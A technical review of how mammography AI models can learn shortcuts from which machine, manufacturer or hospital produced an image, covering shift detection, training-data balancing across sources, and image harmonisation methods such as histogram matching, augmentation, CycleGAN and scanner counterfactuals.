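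Imaging the same women on two machines removes most differences between patients, because each woman's age, breast density and any tumour stay the same. The test also needs few women, since measuring a shift in scores requires no cancers. If the changes in women's scores had the same standard deviation as the scores themselves, 100 healthy women would be enough to estimate the average shift to within about 0.2 standard deviations. Checking whether the model still ranks cancers correctly would also require women with cancer.

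Imaging the same woman on two machines exposes her to radiation she doesn't need. Tsue and colleagues show exams from the two Hologic models side by side, but only to illustrate the difference in appearance. A hospital that replaces its machine can compare exams of the same women from before and after the change. Their breasts will have changed in the meantime, so the hospital would also need a comparison group of women screened twice on an unchanged machine. Even a clear shift in the model's output could reflect either a shortcut or a response to unfamiliar images. To tell these apart, the developer would have to reverse the link between machine and cancer in the training data and show that the shift reversed as well.

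### Identifying the type of shift automatically

A hospital that has just started using a model has new images and scores but no confirmed diagnoses. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method for this situation, which compares new exams with a reference set from the model's validation:

1. Compare the distributions of the model's outputs, using the KS test.
2. Compare image features from a separate network that learned without labels.
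3. If either comparison finds a difference, estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resample the reference set to match it.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, the cause is prevalence shift.
5. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. Check whether matching the prevalence removed a difference in the outputs, in which case both kinds of shift are present.

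The method was tested on EMBED by changing the mix of its six machines, using a model that sorts breasts into four density categories. With 250 new exams, comparing the model's outputs alone detected no more than about 25% of the acquisition shifts, while comparing features from trained networks detected at least 80%. The full method correctly identified the type of shift more than 80% of the time with 250 exams. When prevalence and machines changed together, its accuracy on EMBED was 79% with 250 exams (1,000 images).

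Cancer would be a harder test than density because, at English screening rates, 250 exams would include about two cancers, too few to estimate prevalence reliably. The method also can't distinguish a new machine from a new group of women, since both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded information such as patients' ages.

The large difference in detection rates also implies that a change of machines can be obvious in the images while barely affecting the model's outputs. An alarm from the feature comparison is therefore a reason to compare the model's scores across machines, but it isn't evidence that the model relies on the machine.

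## Training on one manufacturer or several

A developer who finds that a model depends on the machine can start by changing the training data. The developer can train a separate model for each manufacturer, train a single model on images from several manufacturers, or combine data from several hospitals while controlling the frequency of cancer cases from each. Researchers have tried all three on mammograms.

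### Three training sets of equal size

The best-controlled comparison of manufacturers concerns breast density, not cancer. Hickman and colleagues trained three networks of the same design to sort breasts into dense and non-dense, each on images of 2,169 women from the British archive OPTIMAM. They trained one network only on Hologic images, one only on GE images, and one on an equal mix, with 723 women imaged on each of Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. The archive had too few Siemens images to train a network on those alone. No woman appeared in more than one dataset.

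The team tested each network on four sets of new images, from 540 women imaged on Hologic machines, 540 on GE, 395 on Siemens and 552 on an equal mix of the three. The table ranks the networks on each set.

| Test images | Highest AUC | Second | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | Hologic-trained (0.98), level with mix-trained | | GE-trained |
| GE | GE-trained (0.97) | Mix-trained | Hologic-trained (0.56) |
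| Siemens | Mix-trained | Hologic-trained (0.90) | GE-trained |
| Equal mix | Mix-trained | Hologic-trained | GE-trained |

All these differences are statistically significant, apart from the tie on Hologic images. The GE-trained network did badly on images from the other two manufacturers, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.63.

On Hologic images, the mix-trained network matched the Hologic-trained one, although it was trained on images from only a third as many women scanned on Hologic machines. On GE images, the GE-trained network was clearly better than the mix-trained one. One possible reason is that Hologic and Siemens images are fairly similar for a network, so only a third of the mix differed from the rest. Hickman and colleagues suggest adding more GE images.

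To see how much of the drop in AUC from 0.98 on Hologic images to 0.56 on GE images could be due to chance, the researchers trained five more networks on separate sets of Hologic images, using 13,554 women in all. On the Hologic test set, the AUCs ranged from 0.974 to 0.982, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the drop is far larger than the variation among these networks. But the five networks were tested only on Hologic images. Networks that score similarly on familiar images may differ on unfamiliar ones, so a second Hologic-trained network might score quite differently from 0.56 on GE images.

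Hickman and colleagues also estimated a 96% probability that the mix-trained network is better overall than the GE-trained one, but only a 75% probability that it is better than the Hologic-trained one. These estimates depend on the choice of the four test sets, and a hospital that owns only Hologic machines would have no reason to prefer the mix-trained network.

The mix-trained network's training data included all three manufacturers in the test sets, so the experiment shows that a model does better on manufacturers it has trained on. This only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that training on more manufacturers improves generalisation, because the experiment didn't test whether training on several manufacturers helps with a new one. That would require training on two manufacturers and testing on the third, or testing the mix-trained network on images from another manufacturer,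 such as Fujifilm.

The comparison also keeps the number of women fixed, so every Siemens image in the mix replaces a Hologic or GE image. A developer can usually add images without removing any, so the mix should perform better in practice than it does here.

### Density and cancer are different tasks

Estimates of breast density depend on how bright the tissue looks over the whole image, and manufacturers' software alters that brightness. *Development and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools to estimate volumetric breast density* (Ellis, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman with large, dense breasts imaged on a Hologic machine. The software had boosted local contrast to help the radiologist, which made dense tissue look less dense. The raw image gave 433 cubic centimetres of glandular tissue, but a model working from the processed image estimated 209.

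A cancer model relies on more local signs, such as the edge of a mass or a cluster of calcium specks. A change of manufacturer may affect these signs less, and some evidence from commercial products suggests that it does. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer* reports an AUC of 0.93 on Siemens exams and 0.92 on a second manufacturer's, although sensitivity at a shared threshold differed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUC runs from −0.05 to 0.07, which is consistent with a moderate loss but not with a drop as large as the one in the density experiment.

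Sharma and Ng tested a commercial product as one of the two readers of each exam. For each manufacturer and site, the AI and a human reader together were at least non-inferior to two human readers on recall rate, cancer detection, sensitivity and specificity. This is weaker evidence about the AI itself, because a human still read every exam. Arbitration, where a further opinion settles a disagreement, can also correct a model's mistakes on a particular machine before they affect the result. In their simulation, the share of exams going to arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

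The proportion of women labelled as having dense breasts differs by manufacturer. Hickman and colleagues called a breast dense if dense tissue made up more than 9.37% of its volume, as measured by commercial software on the raw image. This cut-off marks the top quarter of the whole study population. Among women imaged on Siemens machines, the median density was 6.87% and the upper quartile was 11.5%, so roughly a third were over the cut-off. The proportion was a quarter for Hologic and slightly less for GE.

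In the mixed training set, the odds of a "dense" label were about 1.5 times as high for a Siemens image as for a Hologic image. A network could therefore gain a little by recognising Siemens images, though far less than in the American and British cancer data, where the odds differed by a factor of about 46. This gain could not raise the AUC within any one manufacturer. The cut-off also falls nearer the middle of the Siemens group, so more of those women are close to it and hard to classify. That may explain part of the Hologic-trained network's drop from 0.98 to 0.90 on Siemens images, but it can't explain all of it, because the mix-trained network did significantly better on the same women.

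One alternative is to set a cut-off for each manufacturer. AuntMinnieEurope's *Removing breast density distribution discrepancies pays off* describes researchers who did this by calculating density percentiles separately for 2,154 Siemens, 540 GE and 255 Hologic exams. They wanted to stop the choice of machine from affecting which women a screening programme counts as high-risk. The method assumes that the women imaged on each manufacturer's machines really do have equally dense breasts. That is doubtful in the British data, because the women imaged on Siemens machines had thinner breasts, so some of the difference in density is probably real.

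### A separate model for each manufacturer

A model trained on images from only one manufacturer can't learn to use the manufacturer as a predictor. Ellis and colleagues trained separate density models for Hologic, Siemens and GE images, and tested each on images from the same manufacturer.

| Manufacturer | Women in training set | Correlation with true density | Error in glandular volume |
|---|---|---|---|
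| Hologic | 27,720 | 0.974 | 106 |
| Siemens | 9,641 | 0.965 | 103 |
| GE | 4,891 | 0.954 | 144 |

The last column is the mean squared error for the view from above. Ellis and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to having less data. That isn't obvious for Siemens, because its error was no larger than Hologic's even though it had about a third as many women. Correlation also depends on how much glandular volume varies among the women, and it seems to have varied less in the Siemens group. For GE, however, the error was more than a third larger than for Hologic.

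The shortage of GE data is a plausible cause. With equal numbers of women, Hickman and colleagues got almost the same AUC from GE images as from Hologic images, so GE images don't seem to be much harder to learn from. But the GE images that Ellis and colleagues used were also older, and the team balanced only the other two manufacturers' images by software version.

Lack of data would be a much bigger problem for detecting cancer than for assessing density. Every woman has a breast density, so the model could learn about density from all 4,891 women in the GE training set. At the English rate of 9 cancers per 1,000 women, a screening sample of that size would include about 44 cancers.

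A separate model for each manufacturer can still learn shortcuts from differences among that manufacturer's images. The Siemens model, for example, was consistently more accurate at one screening site than at another. If a cancer dataset drew its cancers mainly from one of the two sites, a Siemens-only model could learn to recognise that site. A hospital that buys a machine from a new manufacturer would also have no model for it until someone had collected enough images to train one.

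### Balancing two countries

Most developers therefore combine sources. Tsue and colleagues compared three ways of training on American and British exams. Their original model was trained on equal numbers of cancers and non-cancers, regardless of country. The second used half of its cancers and half of its non-cancers from each country, so that the country no longer helped predict the label. The third did the same but excluded diagnostic exams.

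| Test | Original | Balanced by country | Balanced, screening exams only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American screening exams | 0.838 | 0.861 | 0.882 |
| British screening exams | 0.892 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| Average of the two, weighted by cancers (calculated) | 0.884 | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| Both countries pooled | 0.945 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| American diagnostic exams | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.809 |
| British diagnostic exams | 0.745 | 0.764 | 0.743 |

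The pooled AUC fell at each step while the AUC on each country's screening exams rose. The third model's pooled AUC lies between the two countries' AUCs, so the AUC paradox no longer occurs.

When Tsue and colleagues balanced by country, the gap between bias-aligned and bias-conflicting exams narrowed from 0.367 to 0.092, mostly because performance on the conflicting exams improved. Working back from the pair counts, as before, the model's AUC rose from about 0.61 to 0.84 for American cancers against British non-cancers, and fell from about 0.98 to 0.93 for British cancers against American non-cancers. The original model had often scored a British woman without cancer above an American woman with cancer, and the balanced model did so much less often.

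It is less clear why the AUC rose within each country. If the original model had only added a constant to every British score, removing it would not have changed either country's AUC. Something else must have changed, possibly the mix of healthy breasts the model learned from. Going by exam counts, British exams made up about 9% of the non-cancers in the original training batches and 50% after balancing. Healthy British breasts therefore appeared nearly six times as often, which could have improved the model's performance on British exams whether or not the original model had been using a shortcut.

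Chance may also have affected these results. The confidence intervals for the American AUC overlap heavily (0.792 to 0.878 before balancing, 0.818 to 0.898 after). The British intervals barely overlap (0.875 to 0.906 before, 0.905 to 0.931 after), so that improvement is less likely to be due to chance. Both models scored the same exams, so a paired test would have been more sensitive than comparing intervals.

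Tsue and colleagues also sensibly used the average of the two countries' validation AUCs to decide when to stop training. If they had used the pooled AUC, they would have favored whichever version of the model relied most on which country a mammogram came from.

### Leaving out diagnostic exams

Dropping diagnostic exams removed 3,848 of the 9,122 cancers (42%) in the training data and reduced the number in the American data from 3,467 to 850. Even so, the AUC on American screening exams rose from 0.861 to 0.882, and the British AUC barely changed.

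The improvement is small compared with its uncertainty, because the test set has only 102 American screening cancers. A safer conclusion is that removing 42% of the cancers from the training data did no visible harm to screening performance. Cancers found at diagnostic exams may be larger and more obvious, and so less useful for learning to find subtle ones. The model may also have stopped using signs of a diagnostic exam as a shortcut. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it removed the cancers and the shortcut together.

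The model got worse at diagnostic exams, falling from 0.862 to 0.809 in the American data. This matters only if a hospital plans to use the model on women with symptoms.

Another option would be to keep the diagnostic exams and balance cancers against non-cancers within each of the four combinations of country and exam type. But the British diagnostic data include 1,231 cancers and only 546 non-cancers, so balanced training would have to repeat those 546 exams many times. Balancing by machine model as well would double the number of groups to eight, and the training set has just 143 cancers among American screening exams from the older Hologic machine. Tsue and colleagues say they did not try this because of such small numbers.

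Because the screening test sets included only exams from Hologic machines, this experiment tested balancing across hospitals, not manufacturers. The test exams also came from the same places as the training exams. Balancing should help more at a third hospital, where a shortcut based on whether an exam came from St. Louis or Britain would not help, but Tsue and colleagues did not test that.

### Adding only cancers

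A source with no normal exams cannot be balanced, because reweighting cannot create them. In the Newfoundland experiment by Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, the outside collections, CMMD and CBIS-DDSM, supplied only abnormal exams. *An Online Mammography Database with Biopsy Confirmed Types* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists a Siemens Mammomat Inspiration as well as a GE machine among the sources of CMMD, so the added images also brought in a second manufacturer.

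Performance on Newfoundland exams got worse in every case:

| Training data | AUC (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 (0.686 to 0.785) | 66% | 66% |
| With CMMD cases | 0.644 (0.582 to 0.703) | 55% | 63% |
| With CBIS-DDSM cases | 0.640 (0.576 to 0.695) | 55% | 66% |
| With both | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.684) | 53% | 66% |

All three drops are statistically significant by the researchers' test, but the test treats each image as independent. The whole dataset has 149 abnormal exams, and a fifth of patients were held out for testing, so the results depend on about 30 abnormal exams with four images each. The intervals understate the uncertainty, as the researchers acknowledge. They also stress that the drop grew as they added sources, but adding a second outside source lowered the AUC by only about 0.02, which is well within the noise.

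The researchers attribute this to the models learning to detect the source of the exams. The mixed test sets, in which every exam from outside Newfoundland was abnormal, show the extent to which the models could have done so.

Let q be the share of abnormal test images that come from outside. Let A be the AUC for Newfoundland's abnormal images and B the AUC for the outside ones, both measured against Newfoundland's normal images. Then

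mixed AUC = qB + (1 − q)A.

For the model trained with CMMD cases, A is 0.644 and the reported mixed AUC is 0.653. If the model had relied fully on the source, it would have ranked every outside image above every normal one, and B would be 1. The table compares that value with the B implied by the reported result, for three possible values of q.

| Outside share of abnormal test images (q) | Mixed AUC if the model relied fully on the source | B implied by the reported 0.653 |
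|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.65 |

Whatever the share, the model ranked a CMMD image above a normal Newfoundland image only about two-thirds of the time. The same calculation gives similar values for the other two models, at most 0.73. None of the three can have learned to treat outside images as abnormal to any great extent.

The specificities also count against the explanation. CMMD has 3,712 images, so if the team drew abnormal images at random, only about 3 of the 20 in each training batch would have come from Newfoundland. The other 60 images in each batch were normal, and all of them came from Newfoundland. The odds that a Newfoundland image was abnormal would have been about a seventh of what they were in the original training, so a model that recognised the source should have lowered its scores for all Newfoundland images. At an unchanged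 threshold, it would have flagged far fewer healthy women and specificity would have risen well above 66%, but specificity stayed the same or fell slightly.

This is puzzling, because the shortcut was easy to learn. A classifier trained to identify the source, using the same frozen network and training procedure, did so almost perfectly. That information would have helped the model predict abnormality, yet the model apparently didn't use it. Many of the outside lesions were also fairly obvious, so one might have expected even a model with no shortcut to rank them above normal images more than two times in three.

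One possible reason is the stopping rule. The team kept the version of each model with the highest validation AUC. If the validation images came only from Newfoundland, this rule would have favored a version from early in training, before the model had learned much from the outside cases. Another possible reason is an undetected difference between the two experiments. Comparing the scores of outside and Newfoundland images at each stage of training would help determine which explanation is right.

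Crowding out of the local cases remains a reasonable explanation for the lower AUC on Newfoundland exams. The team could easily test this by keeping 20 abnormal Newfoundland images in every batch and adding the outside ones to them. If the AUC still fell, crowding out would not be the reason.

The frozen network limits how far the result applies. Extra cancers could change only the weights in the final layer, so the network could not learn new features from them, which is normally a large part of the benefit of extra data. A fully trainable network might have gained more from the outside cases, but it would also have had more freedom to learn a shortcut.

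### Pooling ten datasets

Germani and colleagues combined many more sources, ten datasets in all. They used foundation models, which are networks already trained on a very large collection of data that can be adapted to new tasks. Using each network's features, they trained a separate classifier on each dataset and a "unified" one on all of them together. The tasks were diagnosis (healthy, benign or malignant), for which seven datasets had labels, and density in four categories, for which eight did.

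Accuracy here is the F1 score, weighted by category size and averaged over the datasets. "Own" means a classifier trained and tested on a single dataset.

| Foundation model | Diagnosis, own | Diagnosis, unified | Density, own | Density, unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MammoCLIP | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| GLORIA | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
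| MedCLIP | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Classifiers trained on pooled datasets did much better than classifiers tested on a dataset they had not been trained on. For diagnosis with MammoCLIP, pooling raised the score from 0.32 to 0.65. But compared with training on data from the same dataset used for testing, pooling made diagnosis worse for all five foundation models and density better for four of them. Each of these differences is small relative to the variation between datasets (standard deviations of around 0.15), but the pattern is fairly consistent.

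The labels may be the reason. All but one of the datasets with density labels included all four density categories, but the diagnoses were much less balanced. CMMD had 1,640 malignant images, 1,102 benign ones and no healthy ones, while a Lebanese dataset had 1,993 benign images and 2 malignant ones. An Iraqi dataset had no benign images. A classifier that recognised the source of an image could rule out some diagnoses from that alone.

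Suppose a classifier could identify each image's dataset perfectly but could not detect disease, and always gave the most common diagnosis in that dataset. Its average weighted F1 score would be roughly 0.47, assuming the images counted as neither benign nor malignant were healthy. MammoCLIP classifiers scored only 0.32 on unfamiliar datasets, so some of the improvement from 0.32 to 0.65 could have come from learning which diagnoses each dataset contains, especially as MammoCLIP's features identify the dataset so clearly. The rest presumably came from learning to recognize disease, but a test on an eleventh dataset would be needed to confirm this.

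Germani and colleagues had reduced the imbalance beforehand by limiting each category to 1,000 patients per dataset. Such a limit shrinks the largest categories but adds no patients to the empty ones.

### When another source helps

Training on images from several manufacturers is not enough by itself. Zufiria and colleagues trained their Galician network on images from four manufacturers, and it still did no better than chance on exams from balanced machines.

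An added source is most likely to help if it includes both cancers and normal exams from the same kind of clinic, and if it covers a machine that the hospital uses. The proportion of cancers in the raw data doesn't have to match the other sources, because sampling can correct it. In the Newfoundland experiment, each batch had three normal images for every abnormal one. Keeping that ratio within CMMD would have required normal exams from the same two Chinese hospitals, but not the 39 per abnormal exam in the Newfoundland data. A few thousand might have been enough, with some repetition. If a developer already has plenty of cancers from one hospital, normal exams from that hospital may help more than additional cancers from elsewhere.

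If normal exams aren't available, a developer can still use the cancers without teaching the model to associate the source with the label. For instance, they could train a network to outline tumours, using the healthy tissue around each tumour as the negative example, so that both come from the same machine. Tsue and colleagues did something close to this in their first stage of training, when they used small patches centred on tumours, but they took the non-cancer patches from other women's breasts, so the link between source and label remained.

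Even training data balanced by manufacturer goes out of date. In the Scottish study by de Vries, *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer*, a software upgrade to the mammography machines tripled a commercial product's recall rate. Balanced training data would have included no images from the new version, and the hospital would have had to wait for enough new cancer cases for retraining. At 9 cancers per 1,000 women, collecting 100 would take about 11,000 screening exams.

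## Making images from different machines look alike

Retraining a network for a new machine requires new cancer cases, which are slow to collect, but altering the images does not. Harmonisation alters images so that a breast looks much the same whichever machine imaged it. Augmentation varies the training images so that the network becomes less sensitive to differences between machines. The methods range from adjusting grey levels to regenerating the whole image with a neural network. Methods that can change an image more can remove more of these differences, but they can also more easily damage the image of a lesion.

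### Matching the greys

Per-image normalisation fixes only the darkest and brightest values, so differences in the contrast curve survive it. Intensity standardisation also fixes points in between. The software learns a standard set of landmarks, usually percentiles, from the histograms of the training images. It then stretches or squeezes each new image so that its own landmarks fall on the standard ones. A grey x between two landmarks p₁ and p₂ becomes

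x′ = s₁ + (x − p₁) × (s₂ − s₁) / (p₂ − p₁),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard values.

Histogram matching does the same for every grey. Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, apply it to breast pixels only, because the large black background would distort the match. Let Cₛ(p) be the share of breast pixels in the source image with grey p or darker, and Cᵣ(q) the same share for grey q in a reference image. The new value of p is

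T(p) = the q that minimises |Cₛ(p) − Cᵣ(q)|.

If 80% of the pixels in the source breast have a grey value of 400 or darker, and 80% of those in the reference breast are at 300 or darker, then 400 becomes 300. This corrects for a machine whose software brightens the middle greys. The order of the greys never reverses, so a mass that was brighter than its surroundings can lose contrast but can't become darker than they are. Blur, grain and sharpening halos mostly remain.

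The method's weakness is that it treats every difference between two histograms as an effect of the machine. Suppose glandular tissue fills 30% of the reference breast and 50% of a denser one. After matching, the darkest 70% of the denser breast, which includes two fifths of its glandular tissue, takes on the shades of fat in the reference.

The LUMINA dataset has 1,824 images from one hospital in Istanbul, taken on machines from six manufacturers. Pan and colleagues report that matching the images' appearance improved the classification of benign and malignant cases, BI-RADS grades and breast density. But 73% of the images came from IMS machines, and only 28 images came from Siemens, GE and Carestream machines combined. The team used cross-validation on the mixed collection, so the result doesn't show how well matching works on images from a manufacturer the model wasn't trained on.

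### Five unfamiliar collections

In *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography*, Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues trained eight object detectors to outline masses, using only Hologic images from the British archive OPTIMAM (2,864 mammograms). They then tested the detectors on Siemens, GE and Philips images from OPTIMAM and on two Portuguese collections, INbreast and BCDR, both from Siemens machines.

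All eight detectors found at least 90% of masses on new Hologic images, at a setting that allowed 0.75 false marks per image. On GE images, they found between 25% and 78%. The team retrained the most robust detector, Deformable DETR, with one change at a time. The table gives its sensitivity at the same false-mark rate.

| Training | Hologic | Siemens | GE | Philips | INbreast | BCDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
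| Unchanged | 95% | 96% | 77% | 80% | 86% | 73% |
| Intensity standardisation | 94% | 93% | 93% | 90% | 97% | 73% |
| Random black dots (Cutout) | 95% | 96% | 84% | 83% | 89% | 67% |
| Random textures (RandConv) | 94% | 96% | 81% | 79% | 79% | 66% |
| Standardisation, black dots and a transformer backbone | 96% | 95% | 98% | 93% | 100% | 77% |

Standardisation raised sensitivity on GE, Philips and INbreast images by more than chance would explain, since the confidence intervals before and after don't overlap. It changes only the grey levels, so the contrast curve must have caused much of the original loss of sensitivity on those images. The breast-density experiments could not separate the effects of the detector from those of the processing, but this result partly does. At least for masses, differences in noise and blur seem to matter less than the contrast curve.

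Standardisation did not improve results on BCDR. It can't change which masses a collection contains, and BCDR has many small ones. One of the improved detectors found only 28% of the BCDR masses under 5 mm. Further training on a fifth of the BCDR images raised that detector's overall sensitivity on BCDR from 73% to 87%, but similar training on each of the other collections brought no gain.

The sensitivities are probably slightly inflated because Garrucho and colleagues chose the detector by its results on these same collections. The GE set is also small, with only 85 masses. They selected only cases with annotated masses, so the false-mark rate doesn't come from ordinary screening. At 0.75 per image, a four-image exam would average three false marks. Because the detectors were trained on images from one manufacturer, the study tests performance on unfamiliar images and can't show whether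 standardisation removes a shortcut.

### Random changes during training

Augmentation changes the training images and leaves the clinic's images unaltered. The software randomly varies contrast, brightness or noise while keeping each image's label, so that the network learns to give the same answer across a range of appearances.

The range of image changes has to be realistic. In the Garrucho study, black dots of one or two pixels helped on most unfamiliar collections. Random textures lowered the detector's overall score, measured across a range of false-mark rates, on all five collections except GE. Histogram equalisation and inverted greys also reduced performance drastically.

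Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *BreastMammo and DenseMammo*, draw the variation from real mammograms instead. They match each training image to a randomly chosen image from another dataset, then blend the result with the original:

new image = α × matched image + (1 − α) × original, with α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Both views of a breast get the same reference. The label stays the same while the grey levels change, so the network can't rely simply on how many pixels are bright. This may make the distortion of dense breasts less harmful here than in fixed matching.

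They trained a density classifier on 1,067 patients from two new datasets and tested it on two others. AUC rose from 0.835 to 0.864 on TNMammo and from 0.817 to 0.861 on LUMINA. Two other methods gave smaller or inconsistent gains. One was MixStyle, which mixes the statistics of a network's internal features. The other swaps the low-frequency part of two images' Fourier transforms, which includes information from the black background as well as the breast. The results are for density only, and a cancer model might gain less because it depends on finer local detail.

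### Working from raw images

With raw images, a developer can use physics to correct for the machine. A raw pixel value is roughly proportional to the number of X-rays that got through the breast. Write I₀ for the value with no breast in the way and I for the value behind it. Let h_f and h_g be the thicknesses of fat and gland along the ray, and μ_f and μ_g how strongly each absorbs X-rays. Then, for a beam of a single energy with no scatter,

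ln(I₀ / I) = μ_f h_f + μ_g h_g.

The machine records the thickness of the compressed breast, H = h_f + h_g, so

h_g = [ln(I₀ / I) − μ_f H] / (μ_g − μ_f).

The value of μ differs between machines with different beams, but the calculated thickness of gland, in millimetres, should be the same. A tumour absorbs X-rays much as gland does, so it would still be visible as extra gland.

Real X-ray beams contain many energies, X-rays scatter, and the breast thins towards its edge, so each machine needs its own calibration. Even after calibration, images differ in grain and blur. Software can add noise and blur to a clean image to imitate a worse detector, but it can't recover detail that a detector never recorded. A simpler option is to run every raw image through the same processing software. Both approaches need the raw images, which few hospitals keep.

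### CycleGAN step by step

A learned translator can change texture and sharpness as well as greys, without anyone specifying how. The obvious training data would be pairs of images showing the same breast on both machines, but such pairs are scarce. CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, needs only two separate collections of images, which can come from different women. To translate between GE and Hologic, it trains four networks together:

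1. A generator, G, turns a GE image x into a Hologic-style image G(x).
2. A discriminator, D_H, receives real Hologic images and G's output, and learns to tell them apart. G learns to fool it.
3. A second generator, F, turns a Hologic image y into a GE-style image F(y), and a second discriminator, D_G, checks F's output against real GE images.
4. F translates G(x) back to GE style, and G translates F(y) back to Hologic style. Training penalises any difference from the original images.

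The penalty in the last step is the cycle loss:

L_cycle = average |F(G(x)) − x| + average |G(F(y)) − y|.

Without it, G could answer every GE image with a convincing Hologic image of some other woman, and D_H would have no grounds for complaint. With it, G(x) has to carry enough information for F to rebuild x. The full objective, as set out in *Paired and Unpaired Image to Image Translation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025), is

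L = L_GAN(G, D_H) + L_GAN(F, D_G) + λ L_cycle,

where each L_GAN term is the contest between a generator and its discriminator, and λ sets the weight of the cycle loss.

### One breast in several styles

Li and colleagues used CycleGAN to pretrain a network in a method called multi-style, multi-view contrastive learning (MSVCL+, 2023). They trained translators between GE, Hologic and United Imaging styles with 1,000 images from each manufacturer. Blending each pair of styles in steps of a tenth gave 27 intermediate styles, for a total of 30 with the three originals.

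They then trained a network on 24,000 images without labels. Two styles of the same mammogram form a positive pair, and so do the two views of the same breast. Images of different women form negative pairs. If z is the network's list of features for an image, and i and j are a positive pair, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where sim measures how similar two lists are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the other images in the batch. The loss falls when the pair's features move together and those of other women move away. A network that encodes the manufacturer's style pays for it, because style is what differs within a pair.

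Finally, they trained the network to detect masses, using 600 labelled images from each of the three manufacturers. The scores below are mean average precision, which is higher when the network finds more masses with fewer false marks. "Familiar" is the average score across the three manufacturers used in training.

| Method | Familiar | Siemens | INbreast | DDSM (film) | Average, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
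| Ordinary contrastive training | 88.3 | 86.2 | 80.5 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| BigAug (random augmentation) | 87.8 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| MSVCL+ | 91.2 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 94.1 | 91.3 |

MSVCL+ also had the best averages on unfamiliar images for density, BI-RADS grades and matching a mass between views. However, each test set has only 100 images, and the scores are unstable. On INbreast, a network started from random weights scored 79.9 and one pretrained on ordinary photographs scored 76.3, even though the pretrained network was far better on the other five test sets. A five-point advantage averaged across three sets is therefore encouraging but uncertain. Using styles alone as positive pairs gave 88.2 on unfamiliar images, so the manufacturer styles don't account for the whole gain.

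### Changing only the machine

A scanner counterfactual is an estimate of how a mammogram would have looked if a different machine had taken it. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, produce one without a discriminator. An encoder compresses the image x, given its machine s, into a code z. A decoder predicts the image from z and s, and the software keeps whatever the prediction missed. It then swaps s for another machine, s′, decodes again and adds the leftover back. Because the team fixed the decoder's variance, their formula reduces to

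x′ = x + [μ(z, s′) − μ(z, s)],

where μ is the decoder's prediction. The new image is the old one plus the change that the decoder associates with the machine. Detail that the decoder ignores passes through untouched, which should protect a faint speck of calcium but also keeps the first machine's grain.

The team trained this model on five machines in the American EMBED dataset, where Hologic's Selenia Dimensions took about 90% of the images. They then used each real image and its counterfactual as a positive pair. With about 2,230 images labelled for density, the AUC rose by 0.7 to 3 percentage points on three of the rarer machines. On a Vietnamese dataset, it rose by 4 to 6 points with 560 to 1,121 labels. These gains mostly disappeared when labels were plentiful.

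A control experiment added the same synthetic images to training without pairing them, and its gains were less consistent, so pairing helped beyond the effect of the extra images. A classifier could still identify the machine from the features with 68% accuracy, down from 85%.

Whether only the machine's look changes depends on what z captures. If one manufacturer's machines imaged women with denser breasts and z doesn't fully capture density, the decoder will treat some of that density as part of the machine's look. CycleGAN has the same problem, and it can be much worse with lesions.

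### Lesions added and erased

A CycleGAN discriminator compares whole collections, so anything more common in one than in the other helps it catch the generator. That includes tumours. Suppose a share π₁ of the source images and π₂ of the target images show a lesion. If the generator erases a fraction e of lesions and adds one to a fraction a of healthy images, the two shares match when

π₁(1 − e) + (1 − π₁)a = π₂.

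Tsue and colleagues used American and British screening exams, with cancer in 0.9% and 31.4% of them, respectively. If each exam is treated as one image, a translator would have to add lesions to 31% of the healthy American images to match the British share by additions alone. To match the American share, it would have to erase 97% of the British cancers. These figures indicate how strongly training would push the generator to add or erase lesions, but they don't predict how many it would actually change, because a real discriminator may overlook small lesions.

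In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari trained CycleGANs to turn one type of brain MRI scan into another. The share of images with tumours was fixed at 50% in the source collection and varied from 0% to 100% in 11 steps in the target collection. As the target share rose, a separate classifier labelled more of the translated images as having tumours. At the extremes, the CycleGANs removed tumours from sick patients' scans and added them to healthy ones. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the counts are rough, but the changes are clearly visible in the images.

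The cycle loss doesn't prevent a generator from erasing a mass. Chu and Zhmoginov (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the generator hides information about the original image in a faint, high-frequency signal. The first generator could therefore remove a visible mass and the second could restore it from that signal, with almost no increase in the cycle loss.

Training on sets of images with equal shares of tumours wouldn't remove every danger either. *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) reports that CycleGANs retrained with identical settings rendered the same tumours differently in head MRI.

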